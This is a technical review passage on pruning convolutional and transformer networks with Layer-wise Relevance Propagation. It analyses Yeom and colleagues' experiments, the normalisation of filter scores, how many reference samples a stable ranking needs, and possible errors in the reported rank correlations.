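For each reference sample, LRP runs backwards from the chosen output unit. For a heatmap, this unit's initial relevance is its logit, but Yeom and colleagues set it to 1 for pruning.

The starting value multiplies all of a picture's scores equally, so it affects the ranking of filters only when one adds up scores from several pictures. If each picture starts at its logit, one with a logit of 20 counts four times as much as one with a logit of 5. For example, filters A, B and C might have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for one picture and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for another. If both pictures start at 1, the totals are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and B is removed first. If they start at their logits of 20 and 5, the totals are 12.5, 7.5 and 5, and C is removed first, although it is the most important filter for the second picture. Starting at 1 does not correct for a constant that the final weights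 add to every logit, because that constant distorts the shares.

Yeom and colleagues propagate relevance with α = 1 and β = 0. A filter has one relevance value per position $p$ of its feature map, and its score is the sum over all positions and all $N$ reference samples:

$$R_{\text{filter}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_p R_p(x_n)$$

No term can be negative under this rule. If a rule allows negative relevance, large positive values in one part of the image could cancel large negative values in another, making a filter that strongly affects the output appear irrelevant.

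The next step ranks the filters of all convolutional layers in one list and deletes the lowest-ranked ones, always 5% of the original number. That is about 211 filters each time in VGG-16 and 1,328 in ResNet-50, which has 26,560 filters in 53 convolutional layers. The reference samples then pass through the smaller network to produce new scores, and the cycle repeats until the network is small enough. For ResNets, Yeom and colleagues first merge batch normalisation into the convolutions.

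Scoring filters by relevance takes about as much computation as scoring them by the Taylor or gradient criteria, which also need a forward and a backward pass for each reference sample.

### One ranking for all layers

Ranking filters from different layers in one list only works if their scores are on the same scale, and raw Taylor scores are not. For example, a network with two filters in each of two layers might have Taylor scores of 0.002 and 0.006 in the lower layer and 0.03 and 0.04 in the upper one. Deleting the two lowest-scoring filters would remove every filter in the lower layer, so nothing from the input would reach the output.

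Molchanov and colleagues deal with this by dividing each score $\Theta_i$ by the Euclidean length of all the scores in its layer:

$$\hat\Theta_i = \frac{\Theta_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Theta_k^2}}$$

In the example, the scores become 0.32 and 0.95 in the lower layer and 0.6 and 0.8 in the upper one, so each layer loses one filter. Yeom and colleagues applied the same normalisation to the weight, Taylor and gradient criteria. Without it, all three did substantially worse, and some runs stopped early because pruning had cut the connection between input and output.

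LRP needs no such step, because conservation already fixes the total. If each picture starts with a relevance of 1, the scores of the filters in each layer of a plain chain such as VGG-16 add up to exactly 1, provided the rule leaves biases out of its denominator. A score of 0.01 then means 1% of the output's relevance at any depth. Conservation also protects a layer from being removed entirely, because as filters are removed, the remaining ones divide the same total, and the last one would receive all of it. In a ResNet, a layer shares the total with the skip connection around it, so the layer can receive very little. But if pruning empties that layer, the signal can still pass through the skip connection.

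Conservation can also be seen as a normalisation built into LRP. Dividing each Taylor score by the sum of the scores in its layer would also give every layer a total of 1. Some layers may matter more than others, so it isn't obvious that every layer should have the same total. With conservation, the user doesn't have to choose how to normalise the scores, but the equal totals affect where filters are pruned.

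In VGG-16, a layer near the input has 64 filters and one near the output has 512. The average filter's share of its layer's relevance is therefore 1.6% near the input and 0.2% near the output, a ratio of eight to one. Under the Euclidean normalisation, filters with equal scores would get 0.125 in the narrow layer and 0.044 in the wide one, a ratio of less than three to one. Pruning with LRP should therefore start in the wide upper layers, which hold 3,072 of the network's 4,224 filters, as Yeom and colleagues observed. Pruning with the Taylor and gradient criteria removed more filters from the lower layers. Layer width can't be the whole explanation, though, because pruning by weight magnitude also removed more filters from the upper layers, despite the Euclidean normalisation.

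Pruning with LRP kept most of the filters in the early layers at first and removed many of them later. Yeom and colleagues explain that these filters were no longer useful as inputs to later layers. A filter near the input receives relevance only through the filters above it, so its score falls when those are removed.

### Pruning with fine-tuning

Yeom and colleagues adapted networks trained on ImageNet to five smaller image collections, training for 200 passes through the data. The collections were Scene 15 (15 kinds of place), Event 8 (eight kinds of sporting event), Oxford Flower 102 (102 kinds of flower), Cats and Dogs, and CIFAR-10. They then removed 5% of the filters at a time, retraining after each step. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent with a fixed share of filters removed.

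| Network | Collection, filters removed | Unpruned | Weight | Taylor | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Scene 15, 55% | 88.59 | 82.07 | 83.00 | 82.72 | 83.99 |
| VGG-16 | Event 8, 55% | 95.95 | 90.19 | 91.79 | 90.55 | 93.29 |
| VGG-16 | Cats and Dogs, 60% | 99.36 | 97.90 | 97.54 | 97.19 | 98.24 |
| VGG-16 | Flower 102, 70% | 82.26 | 71.84 | 72.11 | 70.53 | 74.59 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10, 30% | 91.04 | 93.36 | 93.29 | 93.05 | 93.42 |
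| ResNet-50 | Scene 15, 55% | 88.28 | 80.17 | 80.26 | 78.71 | 85.38 |
| ResNet-50 | Event 8, 55% | 96.17 | 88.27 | 87.55 | 86.38 | 94.22 |
| ResNet-50 | Cats and Dogs, 60% | 98.42 | 97.02 | 96.33 | 93.13 | 98.03 |
| ResNet-50 | Flower 102, 70% | 77.82 | 51.88 | 58.62 | 53.96 | 76.83 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, 30% | 93.55 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 92.76 | 93.23 |

Pruning with LRP gives the highest accuracy in nine of the ten rows. On VGG-16, its lead over the next best criterion is at most 2.5 percentage points. On ResNet-50, the lead is about 5 points on Scene 15, 6 points on Event 8, and 18 points on the flower collection. Removing 70% of the filters with LRP lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the flowers by only one point. Yeom and colleagues also pruned AlexNet and the smaller ResNet-18, and LRP gave the highest accuracy at nearly all pruning rates on almost every collection.

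The results on CIFAR-10 are nearly tied. VGG-16 classified six more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly when pruned by LRP than by weight magnitude, while ResNet-50 classified fourteen fewer. Only 30% of the filters had been removed at that point, and with retraining after each step, any of the four rankings worked well enough.

All four pruned versions of VGG-16 were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the unpruned network. Accuracy on Event 8 and the flowers also rose until about 30% of the filters were gone. Yeom and colleagues suggest that pruning removed filters for ImageNet classes that the smaller datasets don't contain. The pruned networks had also trained for longer, but that alone does not explain the gain on CIFAR-10, because their training error was slightly higher than the unpruned network's. They were still more accurate on new pictures, as one would expect if the full network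 had too much capacity for the task.

### Why the LRP networks needed more arithmetic

The table compares networks with equal numbers of filters, but they need different amounts of computing. On Scene 15, the VGG-16 pruned with LRP used 6.94 billion multiply-accumulate operations (GMAC) per image and the Taylor version used 4.66, compared with 15.5 for the unpruned network. On the flower dataset, the LRP version used 4.50 GMAC and the Taylor version used 2.38.

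The difference comes from where the filters were in the network. VGG-16 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its second layer applies each filter at every pixel position. With 64 input channels and 3 by 3 blocks of weights, a single filter requires 224 × 224 × 64 × 9, or about 29 million, operations. The last convolutional layer has 512 input channels but only 14 by 14 positions, so a filter there requires about 0.9 million. Deleting one filter from the second layer therefore saves as much arithmetic in that layer as deleting 32 filters saves in the last convolutional layer.

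The opposite is true for the number of parameters. Deleting one filter from the last convolutional layer also deletes about 200,000 weights, because each of its 49 outputs connects to all 4,096 units of the first fully connected layer. LRP therefore left VGG-16 with the fewest parameters on every dataset except CIFAR-10. For Scene 15, the table in *Pruning by Explaining* lists 49.7 million parameters after pruning with LRP and 53.1 million with Taylor. The 119.6 million listed for the unpruned network equals the size of its fully connected layers alone, so the count apparently omits the convolutional layers. LRP did not produce the smallest networks on ResNet-50, which has a single small fully connected layer.

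Extra arithmetic does not explain LRP's lead over weight magnitude, because in nine of the ten rows the LRP network was more accurate and used less arithmetic. It may explain some of LRP's lead over the Taylor criterion, because the LRP networks were more accurate but used more arithmetic. Reaching 5 GMAC would require more pruning with LRP than with Taylor, which might eliminate LRP's one-point lead on Scene 15. LRP's much larger leads on ResNet-50 seem more likely to hold. On Scene 15, its network was 5 points more accurate than Taylor's and used 3.01 GMAC compared with 2.45.

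A user who cares mainly about speed can include it in the criterion. Molchanov and colleagues subtract a small multiple of each layer's number of arithmetic operations from its filters' scores, which lowers the ranking of filters in layers that need more computation. The same correction can also be applied to relevance scores, though the layer totals would then no longer be equal.

### Pruning with ten pictures per class

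The experiments without retraining test the rankings more strictly. They also match practical cases that Yeom and colleagues consider, such as a person with a small private photo collection and a mobile phone who lacks the data and computing power to retrain.

In one experiment they picked three ImageNet classes at random, deleted the other 997 output units, and scored the filters on ten pictures per class. They removed filters step by step without any further training, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new classes. All four criteria worked with the same classes and pictures. Averaged over the repetitions, LRP's largest leads in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

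| Network | Over Taylor | Over gradient | Over weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.6 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.8 | 54.5 | 30.2 |

These gaps were measured at whichever pruning rate separated the methods most, so they overstate the typical difference, but they are still very large. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, LRP's 61.8-point lead over Taylor means the Taylor network was at most about 38% accurate, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. In VGG-16, Yeom and colleagues also pruned the fully connected layers. This had little effect on accuracy at any pruning rate, and almost all the loss of accuracy came from pruning the convolutional layers.

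One reason for the gap may be how the criteria weight the pictures. The Taylor and gradient criteria use the loss, and for the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the correct logit is the predicted probability minus 1. A picture that the network classifies with a probability of 0.99 therefore gives a gradient of size 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.6 gives 0.4 and counts 40 times as much. With thirty pictures, two or three uncertain ones may determine the ranking, whereas LRP gives every picture a total relevance of 1. Yeom and colleagues instead credit the continuity of LRP's scores, which change gradually from one picture to the next while gradients change abruptly. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not separate them.

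The second experiment adapted ImageNet networks to distinguish cats from dogs, again with ten pictures of each, 20 repetitions and no retraining. As the pruning rate rose, the accuracy of the networks pruned with LRP increased slightly at first and then stayed close to 100%, while networks pruned with the other criteria lost a lot of accuracy. Yeom and colleagues write that LRP can remove over 99% of the convolutional filters in this experiment. In VGG-16, that would leave at most 42 filters across 13 layers, or about three per layer. Such a small network could hardly distinguish 102 kinds of flowers, so the result is partly due to the easy task.

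In two of the 20 repetitions, VGG-16's accuracy dropped when LRP had removed about 50 to 55% of the filters, then quickly recovered as pruning continued. Yeom and colleagues investigated this at length without finding a cause, and assume that the VGG-16 they had downloaded is an outlier. The other networks showed no such dip under LRP, but both ResNets did under other criteria. Nobody retrained the network between steps, so removing more filters must have restored its accuracy. At least some of the filters left at the low point must therefore have been lowering accuracy once others had gone.

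Neither experiment includes a random ranking. LRP clearly beat three standard criteria, but we can't tell from these figures how well a network would perform with filters removed at random. We also can't tell how many of the other criteria's failures came from removing too many filters from some layers, and how many from choosing the wrong filters within a layer. An experiment could separate these two causes by fixing the number of filters removed from each layer and using each criterion only to choose which ones.

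### From low relevance to safe removal

Later work treated the result as a general principle. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) says early studies showed that removing parameters with low relevance has limited impact on performance. Yasui (2025) similarly credits LRP-based pruning with preserving accuracy better than traditional methods. This is a fair rule of thumb for image classifiers, but a low score doesn't guarantee that removing a unit will have little effect, because relevance divides up an output computed with all units in place, and pruning changes that computation.

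The guarantee does exist for a single unit whose inputs all push in the same direction. If the positive contributions add up to $P$ and there are no negative ones, then deleting inputs with a share $s$ of the relevance lowers the sum by exactly that share. With negative contributions of total size $N$ and no bias, the sum falls from $P - N$ to $(1 - s)P - N$ (or the unit switches off), and the relative loss is

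$$\frac{sP}{P - N}$$

If a unit's positive contributions total $P = 10$ and its negative contributions total $-N = -9$, its activation is 1. Under α = 1, β = 0, an input that contributes 0.5 gets 5% of the unit's relevance, but deleting it halves the activation. The score understates the effect of deletion by a factor of ten, and this factor grows as the positive and negative contributions come closer to cancelling.

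Scores can also fail for units in combination. In the following network, $c$ is evidence for a class that counts only as far as $a_1$ and $a_2$ confirm it:

$$h = \max(0,\; c - a_1 - a_2), \qquad f = c - h$$

Let $c = 1$ and $a_1 = a_2 = 0.8$. Together the two confirming units are more than enough, so $h$ is zero and the output is 1.

| Units removed | $h$ | Output | Relevance of $a_2$ (α = 1, β = 0) | $a_2$ × gradient of output |
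|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | – | – |

At the start, both confirming units score zero under either method, and deleting both at once destroys the output. Ranking again after the first deletion prevents the deletion of $a_2$ if the score is activation times gradient, but not under the positive-only rule. Under that rule, no relevance ever reaches $a_2$, because it affects the output only by reducing $h$, and $h$ only lowers the output.

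Yeom and colleagues delete 211 of VGG-16's filters per step, 5% of the original total, and score each one while the other 210 are still present. Molchanov and colleagues, who acknowledge that parameters are not independent, delete one feature map at a time and retrain before ranking again, which is safer but far slower. For someone pruning without retraining, smaller steps would be a precaution that takes little extra computation, at least in the later stages, when 5% of the original filters is a large part of what remains.

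Redundancy also produces the opposite error, where a filter with high relevance turns out to be dispensable. A classifier only has to give the correct class the largest logit. If that logit is 10 and the next is 2, deleting a filter that contributes 3 to the first and nothing to the second does not change the answer. Keeping such a filter makes the pruned network larger than necessary but does not reduce its accuracy. In small synthetic tests, Yeom and colleagues found that LRP and weight magnitude selected completely different units for removal and left networks of similar accuracy. Evidently, there are many different sets of units that a network can do without. Good accuracy after pruning therefore shows that the network could do without the units LRP selected, but not that those units were the least important ones.

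The positive-only rule can assign zero relevance to inhibitory units, which lower the sums they feed into, as it did to $h_2$ in the earlier two-input network. This is probably less of a risk in a large image classifier than the example suggests. A filter in the upper half of VGG-16 typically feeds 512 filters in the next layer through nine weights each. These 4,608 weights are unlikely to all be negative, so the filter will usually receive some relevance through the positive ones. The risk should be greatest near the output, where a unit may have only two or three outgoing weights left after the surplus classes are removed. However, pruning did the least harm in VGG-16's fully connected layers.

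Inhibition could still explain the dip in VGG-16's accuracy. For example, two filters might contribute 5 and −5 to the logit of the wrong class. The positive-only rule can rank the second filter near zero, and deleting it raises the wrong logit by 5. The network would then make errors until a later step deleted the first filter and lowered the logit by 5 again. Accuracy would fall and recover without retraining, but no one has tested this explanation on those two runs.

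A propagation rule that keeps negative relevance would reveal inhibitory units, but the user would have to choose how to rank them. Ranking by signed score deletes them first, while ranking by absolute value keeps those with a large effect. Molchanov and colleagues faced the same choice when ranking units by the change in loss from removing them. A signed criterion favours deleting units whose removal lowers the loss, but they found that pruning by the absolute change gave better accuracy.

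## How many reference samples give a stable ranking

When Yeom and colleagues pruned image classifiers without retraining, they ranked thousands of filters using only ten pictures per class. Most of the evidence that so few samples can be enough comes from the same paper's experiments on networks that classify points in a plane, for which new samples are easy to generate.

### Pruning networks that classify points

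Yeom and colleagues used three toy datasets. In "moon", two classes form interlocking crescents. In "circle", one class forms a ring around the other. "Multi" has four classes. They trained a network on each dataset, using 1,000 training points per class. Each network had two inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units each, and one output per class. That gives about two million weights, far more than needed to separate a few thousand points, so many of the units are probably unnecessary.

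They then drew between 1 and 200 new points per class, used them to score all 3,000 hidden units, and deleted the 1,000 lowest-scoring units in a single step. Without retraining the network, they measured how many of the original training points it still classified correctly. They repeated this 50 times for each number of samples, with new points each time but the same points for every criterion.

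The ranking by weight magnitude was identical in all 50 repetitions, so the trained network must have been the same each time. The repetitions therefore show how much the result depends on the choice of points, but not whether another network, trained on the same data from a different random start, would need as many points.

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, where $n$ is the number of reference samples per class. Weight magnitude uses no samples, so it has only one value per dataset.

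| Dataset | Unpruned | Weight | LRP, $n=1$ | LRP, $n=5$ | LRP, $n=100$ | Taylor, $n=1$ | Taylor, $n=5$ | Taylor, $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 99.90 | 99.60 | 85.01 | 99.86 | 99.85 | 79.80 | 84.70 | 94.77 |
| circle | 100.00 | 97.10 | 70.23 | 99.89 | 100.00 | 68.35 | 87.18 | 97.04 |
| multi | 94.95 | 91.00 | 62.98 | 91.85 | 91.25 | 34.28 | 77.34 | 84.76 |

With one sample per class, pruning by LRP seriously damaged the networks. With five, they were almost as accurate as before pruning on the two-class datasets and about three points less accurate on "multi". Using 100 samples instead of five brought little or no further gain, and accuracy on "multi" fell slightly. The Taylor criterion improved much more slowly, and with 100 samples per class it was still worse than LRP with five. The gradient criterion was mostly slightly worse than Taylor.

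These numbers are per class. Five samples per class means ten points in the two-class datasets and twenty in "multi".

LRP compares less favorably with weight magnitude. At five samples per class, it was ahead by 0.3 points on "moon", 2.8 on "circle" and 0.9 on "multi". These leads are small, and LRP needed a handful of samples to overtake a criterion that needs none. Its large leads over weight magnitude came on ImageNet networks cut down to three classes, where reference samples indicate which classes to keep. The toy networks have no surplus classes, so reference samples help less.

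One sample per class probably fails because a ReLU unit that is inactive at every reference point receives zero relevance, even if it contributes strongly to the network's output elsewhere. Each unit in the first hidden layer is active only on one side of a straight line through the plane. If each were active at half of all points, independently of the other points, two reference points (one per class) would leave about 750 of the 3,000 units with a score of zero, and ten (five per class) would leave about three. The real number falls more slowly because neighbouring points activate mostly the same units, but the drop may still explain why accuracy rises so steeply between one and five samples per class.

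On the "multi" dataset at $n = 1$, the Taylor and gradient criteria have the same average accuracy, 34.28%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. This is odd because averages over 50 repetitions would hardly agree to two decimal places unless the two criteria had removed largely the same units. Something about the single-sample case may have overridden the difference between the criteria, so the size of the jump from one to five samples is less reliable here than on the other two datasets.

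Accuracy on the training points shows whether pruning preserved what the network had learned. For a harder test, Yeom and colleagues drew 500 new points per class and added strong random noise, which lowered the accuracy of even the unpruned networks. Pruning with LRP gave the most accurate pruned network on two of the three datasets, and pruning by weight magnitude gave the most accurate one on "moon". With five or more reference samples per class, only LRP kept both the average accuracy and its variability close to those of the unpruned network on all three datasets.

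### Stable accuracy, stable sets and a stable order

"Stable" can refer to the accuracy of the pruned network, the set of units at either end of the ranking, or the order of all the units. If the whole order stays the same, so do the sets, and if the set of removed units stays the same, so does the accuracy. The reverse isn't true. For example, accuracy can be stable even if every new group of samples selects different units for removal, because a network may have many different sets of units that it can do without.

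Yeom and colleagues measured the stability of the sets by their overlap, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of the smaller one. They used 50 groups of reference samples and averaged the overlap over all 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of rankings. The table gives the results for ten samples per class and sets of 250 units. Two random sets of 250 units out of 3,000 would have an average overlap of 250/3,000, or 0.083.

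| Dataset | Removed first: Taylor | Removed first: gradient | Removed first: LRP | Kept longest: Taylor | Kept longest: gradient | Kept longest: LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moon | 0.920 | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.508 | 0.685 | 0.926 |
| circle | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.840 | 0.483 | 0.635 | 0.936 |
| multi | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.786 | 0.463 | 0.755 | 0.941 |

LRP was very consistent about which 250 units to keep longest. Only 15 to 19 of them changed from one group of samples to the next, whereas about half changed under the Taylor criterion. LRP had no such advantage for the first 250 units removed. The overlap there was between 0.79 and 0.95, and the Taylor and gradient criteria were slightly more consistent on "circle" and "multi".

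According to Yeom and colleagues, accuracy varies so much with the Taylor and gradient criteria because these criteria don't consistently select the same units to keep. That is plausible, but these overlaps don't establish it. The experiment removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked units, about a third of the total, so a unit could rank in the top 250 for one group of samples and 400th for another and be kept both times. How much the pruned network changes between groups depends on the overlap among the 1,000 units removed. Yeom and colleagues put those figures in their code repository, and the paper compares the groups only for sets of 250.

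For comparisons between different criteria, the paper does report sets of 1,000 units, for which chance overlap is 0.33. The units removed by LRP overlapped with those removed by weight magnitude at 0.38 on "moon", 0.42 on "circle" and 0.25 on "multi". Two random choices would overlap about as much, so "nearly unrelated" would be more accurate than Yeom and colleagues' description of the two solutions as completely different. The difference is larger for sets of 250 units, where the overlap on "moon" was only 0.002, far below chance. The two criteria must have systematically selected different units there, as would happen if their lowest-ranked units were in different layers.

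Removing either set of 1,000 left the networks about equally accurate, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that a ranking is stable. Stable accuracy is enough if the goal is only a smaller network, but concluding from the ranking which units carry out a task requires at least that the sets be stable.

### A rank correlation that does not fit

Yeom and colleagues use rank correlation to compare the order of the units between groups of samples. With ten samples per class, the correlations are 0.14 to 0.16 for LRP, 0.10 to 0.15 for the gradient criterion and 0.07 to 0.08 for Taylor. Yeom and colleagues interpret LRP's low correlations and high overlaps to mean that new samples cause only minor local changes in the order.

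Minor local changes would give a much higher correlation. If $d_i$ is the number of places by which unit $i$ moves between two rankings of $N$ units, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

If each of the 3,000 units moved 100 places, the correlation would still be 0.993. A correlation of 0.15 means a root-mean-square shift of about 1,130 places, compared with about 1,225 for two unrelated rankings.

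Such a large reshuffling is not compatible with the overlaps either. Imagine two rankings that agree on which 250 units are at the bottom and which 250 are at the top, while the order within these groups and the whole order of the other 2,500 units are random. The 500 units at the ends are on average 1,375 places from the middle of the list, and they alone produce a correlation of

$$\rho \approx \frac{\tfrac{500}{3000} \cdot 1375^2}{3000^2 / 12} \approx 0.42$$

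The actual overlaps for LRP are a little below 1, which lowers this to between 0.36 and 0.39. The same calculation gives about 0.3 for Taylor. In every case, the reported value is less than half the calculated one.

The correlation would fall to 0.15 only if the units in the middle appeared in roughly opposite orders for different groups of samples. Fifty rankings can't all be opposites of one another, because the average correlation between all pairs of 50 rankings of the same units can't be lower than −1/49, or about −0.02.

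So the reported figures are probably not ordinary rank correlations over all 3,000 units. The paper does not specify the calculation. It may cover only the 250 units in a set, whose internal order could well be unstable. Or the code may have correlated two sorted lists of unit numbers instead of the units' ranks, which is an easy mistake to make. Suppose one ranking puts four units in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 and another puts them in the order 4, 2, 1, 3. Only the first two have changed places, so the rank correlation is 0.8. Correlating the unit numbers as listed gives 0.2.

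Neither explanation would affect the overlaps. But the paper's correlations can't be used to judge how stable the whole order is, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim that LRP reshuffles most of the network.

### Why the ends settle before the middle

Sampling error alone would make some parts of a ranking more stable than others. Suppose two filters have average relevance shares of 0.017 and 0.015, which are typical values in a layer of 64 filters. The gap δ is 0.002. For a single picture, the difference between their shares varies around this gap, say with a standard deviation σ of 0.01. If the pictures are independent and the average over $n$ of them is roughly normally distributed, the probability that the sample puts the two filters in the right order is

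$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten pictures, the argument is 0.63 and the probability is 74%. To reach 97.5%, the argument has to be 1.96, which takes

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 96 \text{ pictures.}$$

The number of pictures needed depends on the square of the gap, so it varies greatly between pairs of filters. In the following table, the standard deviation is fixed at 0.01.

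| Pictures | Gap 0.0002 | Gap 0.002 | Gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 58% | 97.7% |
| 5 | 52% | 67% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 53% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 58% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 61% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Needed for 97.5% | 9,604 | 96 | 1 |

A few units with very high relevance will rank clearly above the rest after a handful of samples. The lowest-ranked units differ little in average relevance, but they also vary little between samples, because a unit that is almost never active has a relevance near zero in every sample. Many units in the middle of the ranking have similar averages and vary a good deal from one sample to the next, so their order can remain close to random even with 200 samples.

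A set of selected units is also more stable than their order, because units far from the cutoff can change rank without entering or leaving the set. Its stability therefore depends on where the user sets the cutoff. Removing the lowest 5% may be quite reproducible, but a cutoff in the middle of the ranking, where many units have similar scores, will separate units that can't be ranked reliably with ten samples.

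Mistakes in the middle of the ranking lose little relevance. If the two filters in the example swap places, the user deletes a share of 0.017 instead of 0.015. The average loss from a decision between two filters is the gap between them multiplied by the chance of getting their order wrong. With ten pictures and this spread, that is at most 0.0005, whatever the gap. Nearly tied filters are often in the wrong order but hardly differ, and filters that differ a lot are rarely in the wrong order. This could be why accuracy levels off at five samples even though part of the ranking is still noisy. This explanation assumes that relevance predicts the effect of deletion, but the earlier examples of cancelling and redundant units showed that it does so only roughly.

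The Taylor criterion's need for more samples also fits this picture. Yeom and colleagues credit the continuity of LRP's scores, but the extra weight that Taylor scores give to uncertain samples could contribute as much. If sample $i$ has weight $w_i$, the average is about as reliable as one over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted samples. With nine confident samples of weight 0.01 and one uncertain sample of weight 0.4, this number is 1.5. The user has processed ten samples but obtains the precision of one or two. The toy networks classified nearly all points correctly on two of the datasets, so confident samples with tiny weights must have been common there. Under LRP, all ten samples count equally.

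### Rankings that agree on the same mistake

Yeom and colleagues also compared the LRP rankings from ten samples per class with those from other numbers of samples, because overlap between groups of ten shows only that those groups give similar rankings. The table gives the overlap for sets of 250 units.

| Samples per class compared with ten | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed first, moon | 0.687 | 0.865 | 0.942 | 0.951 | 0.950 |
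| Removed first, circle | 0.689 | 0.795 | 0.831 | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| Removed first, multi | 0.142 | 0.625 | 0.773 | 0.779 | 0.762 |
| Kept longest, moon | 0.676 | 0.810 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| Kept longest, circle | 0.698 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.946 | 0.954 |
| Kept longest, multi | 0.160 | 0.697 | 0.890 | 0.940 | 0.933 |

In Yeom and colleagues' toy experiments, consistency peaks at five or ten samples only on "multi". On "moon" and "circle", the overlap for the units kept longest continued to rise slowly up to 200 samples. They nevertheless conclude that consistency always peaks at five or ten samples, and that this number is enough for pruning their toy models.

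The overlap also levels off partly because every comparison uses a ranking from ten samples, whose errors limit the overlap however good the other ranking is. If the ranking from 200 samples is close to the final one, an overlap of 0.76 on "multi" means that about a quarter of the first 250 removals chosen with ten samples per class are wrong. Comparing pairs of rankings from 200 samples each would show how far the ranking can still improve.

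On "multi", the ten-sample rankings agreed slightly less with rankings from 200 samples than with each other. The overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.76 for the units removed first, and from 0.94 to 0.93 for those kept longest. If the errors of the ten-sample rankings were purely random, each should agree better with an accurate ranking than with another ten-sample one. The ten-sample rankings must therefore share some errors that the larger samples correct.

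Units that the network rarely uses could cause errors of this kind. Suppose a unit matters for one sample in a hundred and has no relevance for the rest. A group of ten samples has a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of including none for which the unit matters, and two such groups have an 82% chance of both missing it. In most pairs, both rankings would then wrongly show the unit as useless. With 200 samples, the chance of missing it falls to 13%, and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one relevant case. No one has tested whether this happened on "multi", but the calculation applies to any network with rare features.

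High overlap is therefore necessary for trusting a ranking, but not sufficient. Drawing the same number of samples from each class helps because it ensures that every class is included, but the sample can still miss unusual members of a class.

### From points to photographs

In the ImageNet experiments without retraining, LRP beat the other criteria with ten pictures per class. All of these experiments used ten, so they don't show whether five would have worked as well or fifty would have worked better.

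Yeom and colleagues also ran a stricter test of small samples than the easy task of telling cats from dogs. They paired collections of aircraft, cars and birds, so that a ResNet-50 had to tell, for example, any bird from any aircraft. They ranked the filters using ten pictures from each collection, tested the pruned network on 2,048 others, and repeated this 20 times. The ten bird pictures could show at most ten of the 200 species in that collection. Ranking by LRP still allowed the largest share of filters to be removed before accuracy began to fall, with weight magnitude second, although the network could lose fewer filters than in the cats-and-dogs task. Ten varied pictures were evidently enough to find filters for "bird" in general. Filters for a particular species would be harder to identify this way, but this task did not need them.

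Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) varied the number of reference samples in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*. They pruned filters from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, without retraining it, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The results were stable with at least ten reference images per class, and adding more made no further difference. With fewer than ten, they could not prune the network as far.

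This confirms the figure of ten but not the figure of five. It also shows that continuity isn't necessary for ten pictures per class to be enough, though it may still reduce the number needed. The experiment used the ε rule in all layers with ε set to one millionth, so the scores were practically activation times the gradient of the logit, which is not continuous. The Taylor criterion's use of the loss is a more likely reason for its poor results with small samples, although a direct test would have to compare the gradients of the logit and the loss on the same pictures.

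Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues got a different result for ViT-B-16, a transformer that classifies images by processing each one as a sequence of small patches. They pruned from either its 144 attention heads, which pass information between patches, or the about 46,000 neurons in its linear layers. In both cases, the number of reference samples made no difference to how well or how reliably the pruning worked.

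For the attention heads, part of the reason may be that the ranking itself matters less. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues averaged accuracy on three-class tasks over 20 pruning rates from 0 to 95%. Removing heads in random order gave 0.76, compared with 0.85 for the ε rule. If a random order does that well, a few ranking errors from a small sample can't do much harm. On ResNet-18, random removal gave only 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the best LRP setting. The same explanation is less convincing for the transformer's linear layers, where random removal gave 0.59 and the ε rule 0.83.

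The claim that five to ten samples per class are enough therefore has only partial support beyond toy models. Ten per class gave stable pruning results on ResNet-18, and the number of samples made no difference for the transformer. The evidence for five comes from a toy experiment on two-dimensional points. Both studies of photographs measured accuracy after pruning, but neither reports how much the selected filters overlap between different sets of photographs. It is still unknown whether different sets of ten photographs per class would lead to the same selection, and the sampling-error calculation suggests that the selection would often differ for filters near the cut-off.

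### Checking a sample before relying on it

A user can measure the overlap on their own network. Someone with forty pictures can split them into two groups of twenty, rank the filters on each, and compare the sets that each ranking would remove. The comparison should use the number of filters to be removed, because overlap depends on the cut-off. It also needs a correction for chance. If the plan is to remove half of the filters, two random choices already overlap at 0.5. With $k$ of $N$ filters removed, the corrected value is

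$$\frac{\text{overlap} - k/N}{1 - k/N}$$

which is 0 for random agreement and 1 for identical sets. By this measure, an overlap of 0.75 when removing half of the filters is only 0.5. The check uses half the pictures for each ranking, so it slightly understates the stability of a ranking based on all of them, and it won't reveal features that are missing from both halves.

There is little reason to stop at ten pictures when more are available. Ranking with a hundred takes ten times as long, but this is still a tiny fraction of the computing needed for retraining. Results for small samples matter to users who have no more pictures. If such a user prunes in steps, ranking again on the same ten pictures accounts for the units already removed but does not reduce the sampling error, because every ranking is based on the same unrepresentative pictures.

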